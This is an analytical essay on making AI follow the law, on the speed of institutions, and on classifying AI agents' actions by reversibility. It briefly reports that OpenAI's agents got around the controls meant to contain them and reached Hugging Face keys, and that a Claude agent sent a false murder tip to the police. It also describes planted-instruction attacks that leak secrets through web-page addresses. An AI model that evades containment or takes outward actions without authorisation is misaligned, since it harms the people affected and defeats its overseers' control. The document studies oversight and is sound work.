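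Users could check an AI's important readings of the law with a model from another company. If each model were wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only 0.25% of the time. But developers train their models on many of the same texts, so the figure would be between 0.25% and 5%. Once someone discovers a mistake, the developer can correct it in every copy it runs, far faster than 1,000 law firms could retrain their staff. Downloaded copies would keep the old reading until their owners replaced them.

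### New law still arrives slowly

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* argues that legal alignment partly updates itself. When a legislature amends a statute, the standard the AI should follow changes too, without anyone having to write a new goal. A system that looks up the current statute could comply with an amendment on the day it takes effect. This would remove much of the delay between passing a law and enforcing it, which was a large part of the problem with Grok.

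Making AI systems follow the law would not shorten the time it takes to pass one. In December 2025, a Grok that obeyed British law would have refused to post intimate images of women without their consent, because sharing them was already a crime. It could still have made the same images for a user in private, since the offence of creating them did not take effect until February 2026.

Laws written for people may also permit actions that become harmful only when machines do them. For example, anyone may write to the local council every week to object to a planning application. If a million AI agents did this for a million residents, the council could no longer read all the letters, even though each one would be lawful. Legislators would have to notice the problem and agree on a limit, and until they did, even agents that strictly followed the law would keep sending letters.

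## Faster institutions and reversible actions

A council that receives a million letters from AI agents could use AI to read them. If legislators, officials and judges all worked faster with AI's help, they could stop an error before it did as much harm. Engineers can also build AI agents whose mistakes are easier to undo, which gives institutions more room to correct them.

### AI representatives

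*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a company whose AI system obtains permits for a huge construction project before the people it will displace can respond democratically. The paper proposes giving these people AI representatives that would negotiate limits on the project in real time and record their reasons for others to audit.

These representatives would have to work out what people want in situations nobody has asked them about. Past choices are a poor guide, because somebody who scrolls through a website for hours may be following a habit she dislikes. Edelman and colleagues prefer a "moral graph". A language model interviews people about what they pay attention to in a difficult choice. Other participants then judge whether a person who moved from one of these values to another would have become wiser, and a computer combines their judgements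 to find the values judged wisest overall. In a trial with a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and the result fair, even if their own value had not won. But judgements about wisdom can form a cycle, as Ana, Ben and Chloe's votes did, and the computer would then have to break the cycle by a rule its designers had chosen.

Edelman and colleagues also write that a representative which extrapolates from people's earlier preferences isn't accountable to them and wrongly assumes their preferences stay the same. They hope that better models of value will help, but they leave open how a representative can be legitimate if it acts too fast for anyone to oversee. Voters can remove a bad member of parliament at the next election, but an AI representative could settle thousands of planning disputes in an afternoon, and removing it the next day would not reopen them.

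In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tried a modest version on a public website. Each user's agent interviews her, keeps notes on her views and joins debates while she is away. It writes an opinion on her behalf and ranks the joint statements other agents proposed, and a voting rule picks the winning statement. By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates.

Agents wrote more similar opinions when they relied on their notes than when they first interviewed their users about the topic. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one, although only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The language model's own view of the subject may have replaced the users' views.

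Users could correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email showed them the action most likely to have misrepresented them, but only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion. Correcting an agent's notes didn't change the opinions it had already given in similar debates, so users with the busiest agents had the most to correct. The website made it much quicker to take part in a debate, but correcting an agent still took a person's time.

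Other proposals give AI a smaller role. Caputo would like agents to attend public consultations for people who can't, but is wary of letting them make decisions in people's place. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) proposes using "digital twins", models of individual citizens, only to support human decisions.

### Measured speed and measured error

The British Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers small trials of two tools between May and December 2024. One tool summarised the transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. Officials with a summary reviewed the transcript 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. The other tool searched the department's information about applicants' home countries and saved 37 minutes a case. Checks on a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without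 the tools.

However, specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed 9% of them as inaccurate or incomplete. The saving of 23 minutes doesn't account for the specialists' time. If the department dropped their checks, officials would receive faulty summaries at about that 9% rate. Officials could still consult the transcripts, but that would take up some of the time the summaries are meant to save. The trials also measured working time, not how long applicants waited for an answer. In spring 2026 a minister told Parliament that the summarising tool was not yet in operational use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*.

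The US Department of Transportation is more ambitious. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the department planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days. "We want good enough," he said. These are targets for speed, with no matching target for accuracy. At a demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the text of the regulation was missing. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals, and some of its staff feared that mistakes would kill people.

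Drafting is only one stage of making a rule. Suppose a rule takes 24 months: four for officials to notice the problem, six for drafting, and 14 for consultation, review and lawsuits. Cutting the drafting to 20 minutes would still leave 18 months. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk had led, said AI would save 93% of the hours that rulemaking takes and help to rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, observed that the expected surge in regulatory actions had not yet arrived. Faster drafting also saves no time if an agency has to start again after two years in court. Former officials have warned that courts may overturn rules written with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

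In October 2025 two American federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft rulings containing serious errors. Lawyers had pointed out the errors and the judges had withdrawn the rulings, so the adversarial process worked in both cases. But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that by November 2026 officials were close to shelving the judiciary's attempt to write its own rules for AI.

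### Rules that change too fast

Even if AI made no mistakes, fast lawmaking could cause problems. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that AI agents might produce new rules so quickly that nobody could know what the law was at any moment. In 1788, Madison had the same worry about busy legislatures. Kolt adds that people might not understand AI judges' reasoning, or might be unable to meet AI legislators' standards, such as a duty to guard against an enormous number of risks. A rule that adjusted itself to each situation would no longer be a public rule for everybody, and Kolt thinks it would amount to arbitrary power.

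Johnston (2023), in *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, is much more hopeful about law and considers it the best way to make AI safe, but he also wants checks on how fast it can change. He would have legislators analyse and simulate a law before passing it, then quickly find and fix its faults. He also suggests cooling-off periods for certain transactions, so that people can keep up with faster machines.

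A legislature that can fix mistakes within a day can also pass bad laws that quickly. One solution is to let fast measures expire. The Italian government can issue a decree with immediate legal force, but the decree lapses unless parliament turns it into law within 60 days. This deadline limits how long a hasty mistake can last, and the government can still respond to an emergency immediately. But the deadline has to be enforced. Italian governments used to reissue lapsed decrees repeatedly, until the Constitutional Court stopped them in 1996.

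### Perfect enforcement

Officials today catch only some of the people who break a law. Kolt argues that AI agents could catch nearly all of them, however minor the offence, and that this would make bad laws harder to change. A test case like Homer Plessy's takes time to organise, and with perfect enforcement people could be punished before any court heard the case.

Suppose a town bans handing out leaflets without a permit. A thousand people a month do it anyway, and wardens catch one in 50. If a court strikes down the ban after a year, the town will have issued 240 fines. If cameras and AI had caught everybody, the town would have issued 12,000 fines had people kept handing out leaflets, but they would probably have stopped in the first month. That would also have stopped the leaflets that explained what was wrong with the ban.

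President Ulysses Grant argued for strict enforcement in 1869, saying he knew no better way to get bad laws repealed. Lax enforcement lets officials choose whom to punish, and they seldom choose people with influence. If those people were fined too, a bad law might soon be repealed. But this works only when the people who suffer have influence, and most of the people Robodebt billed had little. Perfect enforcement would be less dangerous if appeals were equally fast and no penalty applied until the appeal was decided.

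### AI at every stage of correction

In *Lessons from the Invention of Law*, an essay written in dialogue with Claude, Hanazawa denies that speed is the decisive problem. Nuclear weapons, the internet and financial crises all sped up events, Hanazawa argues, yet inspectors, courts and legislatures went on correcting mistakes. AI differs from earlier technologies and institutions because it can take part in every stage of correction. The printing press spread information and bureaucracies carried out decisions, but AI can select the information, identify the objections, assist the judge and draft the amendment. If a few opaque systems did all of this, people might lose the ability to correct their institutions while believing they still had it.

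The historical part of this argument is too comforting. Legislatures reformed financial regulation in response to the 2008 crisis, but only after millions of people had lost their jobs or homes. Speed can also do serious damage by itself. Knight Capital lost its money in 45 minutes, even though no AI had taken over the process of correction.

Hanazawa's other claim fits what is happening in American rulemaking. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the Treasury has a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, while other agencies are developing tools to sort public comments. Some judges use AI for legal research. No rule is known to have passed through AI at all these stages, but outsiders could hardly tell if one had. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking,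 and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, points out that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rules. Someone who wants to challenge the practice in court therefore doesn't know which rule to challenge.

Hanazawa recommends that AI act as a witness. It could collect past cases and analyse a conflict, and people would then decide. This is sensible, but a witness who has read everything for the judge has a great deal of influence, so somebody must be able to cross-examine it. The Home Office's summarising tool is such a witness. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration law network, asylum seekers do not see what the tools produce and apparently don't even learn that officials are using them. An applicant who could read the summary of her case would notice at once if it left out her brother's arrest.

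### Five classes of action

Even faster institutions would respond too late to harm that nobody can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) therefore sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes by how far people or the agent can reverse them. Before an agent acts, software checks the action's class to decide whether to ask a person first.

| Class | Can anyone undo it? | Example | Suggested rule |
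|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | There is nothing to undo | Reading a file | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further step gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Only with another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to an account | Ask every time |
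| R4 | No | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act without a person's authorisation |

An action counts as R1 only if the agent has a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Any action that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. They judged that 333 only read information and that 115 of the other 203 make irreversible changes. These ratings are rough. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's help, he agreed with 75 and placed another 67 in a less reversible class. If his review was right, agents can undo less than the original ratings suggest.

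### What happened when they tried to undo things

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether an agent's actions could be undone. In one test, an agent edited a file, and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four trials. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit, and when both had edited the same line, it stopped without changing the file. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created restored the database to its original state but also deleted a row someone else had since added.

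The outcome could depend on details that few users would know. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab with an unsaved draft in a plain text box, Chromium and Firefox restored the draft but Safari did not. All three browsers lost the draft if it was in an editor with formatting.

Restoring a file also doesn't undo what people did while it was wrong. Suppose an agent changes a dose in a hospital's chart from 5 milligrams to 50 at nine o'clock, and a technician restores the chart perfectly at ten. If a nurse followed the chart at half past nine, the patient has already had the larger dose. The edit looked like R1, but it stopped meeting the conditions as soon as somebody relied on it. Similarly, if an agent emails a company's customer list to a stranger, the stranger will still have it after the company restores its own copy.

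Few developers seem to have built even a way to restore the file. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. It found that rollback was the rarest capability, and that the ability to undo outside effects such as payments was rarer still. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers and public documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed how the agent used its tools and 37 clearly showed how its actions were monitored, but only two clearly showed a means of recovery and only one clearly showed how a person could contest what an agent had done. Developers may have safeguards that they don't publish, but the people affected can't use a complaints procedure they don't know about.

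A whole task's reversibility is also hard to sum up in one figure. *Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes a "reversibility ratio", the share of a task's actions that either change nothing or can be rolled back. If an agent reads 19 files and then emails a patient's medical records to the wrong address, the ratio is 95% even though the harm is permanent. Waghmare and Sufi avoid this problem within a single action by classifying the action by its least reversible effect.

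### The cost of asking

Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to find out how often the rules would interrupt people. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions to make the agent do harm. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of the runs where the attack succeeded.

| Rule | Harmful actions stopped for approval (of 29) | Requests for approval in 1,209 harmless runs |
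|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Use the reversibility classes and track what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |

The last rule caught 11 more harmful actions than asking about every change, with only nine more requests. All 11 involved fetching a web page, which looks like reading but can leak a secret if the agent puts it in the address. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the rule caught only 18 harmful actions. The classes did not reduce interruptions either. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request.

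Runs average about 1.6 requests, so a person who took ten minutes to answer each one would delay the average task by 16 minutes. A person who answers requests instantly may not be reading them. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests lead to fatigue and superficial consent, and they recommend asking mainly before actions that are important and hard to reverse.

Asking a person to approve fewer actions can be safer, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and one employee has eight hours to approve them. If she has to approve them all, she has less than three seconds for each and may catch two of the harmful ones. If the software asks her only about the 200 least reversible, which include eight of the harmful ones, she has more than two minutes for each and may catch seven. Three harmful actions would then go ahead instead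 of eight, and the two she never saw would be among the easier ones to undo.

Such a rule might have prevented the false murder tip. Submitting a form to the police sends information to outsiders, so it belongs in R4, and Claude would have had to wait for a person's approval. But the software would have needed to recognise that a click on a web page was sending information. The rule would have done much less against OpenAI's agents, which had already got around the controls meant to contain them.

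Delaying an action is sometimes the best way to make it reversible. Some email programs wait up to 30 seconds before they send a message, so the user can cancel it. Exchanges can cancel a trade after it happens, but most other actions are easier to stop beforehand. Johnston's cooling-off periods work on this principle. The delay has to be long enough for somebody to notice a mistake, and a rescue service or a hospital often can't wait that long.

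### Harms that remain

Faster institutions and reversible actions cannot help people who have already died. If a badly written safety rule causes a derailment in its first week, the Department of Transportation might replace the rule within 30 days, but only future passengers would benefit. Where a system's mistakes can kill, people have to check its decisions before it acts on them.

Published secrets are nearly as hard to deal with. Hugging Face could replace the passwords and keys that OpenAI's agents had reached, which made the old ones useless to anyone who had kept a copy. But nobody can replace a medical history, or make a violent man forget his former wife's new address. Even if a court orders a website to remove the address within an hour, he may already have read it.

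Harm can also come from many small actions that are each easy to reverse. Kolt warns that billions of AI agents might make rapid decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together. Suppose 200 shops use AI agents to buy milk, and on the same morning all of them switch from a local dairy to a slightly cheaper one. Any shop could switch back the following week at almost no cost, so each order would fall into a low class. But by then the dairy may have laid off its staff and sold its cows. Waghmare and Sufi's software follows what one agent does during a session, so it would not flag any of the 200 orders. Nobody can see all the milk orders and halt them, as a stock exchange could with trades.

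The same can happen inside an institution that uses AI to work faster. Since January 2025, the Department of Transportation has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. Some of its rule writers have decades of experience. The department could stop using Gemini tomorrow, but if the people who know how to write safety rules leave while Gemini is doing the drafting, it will need years to train others. Until then, fewer people will be able to tell when Gemini is wrong.
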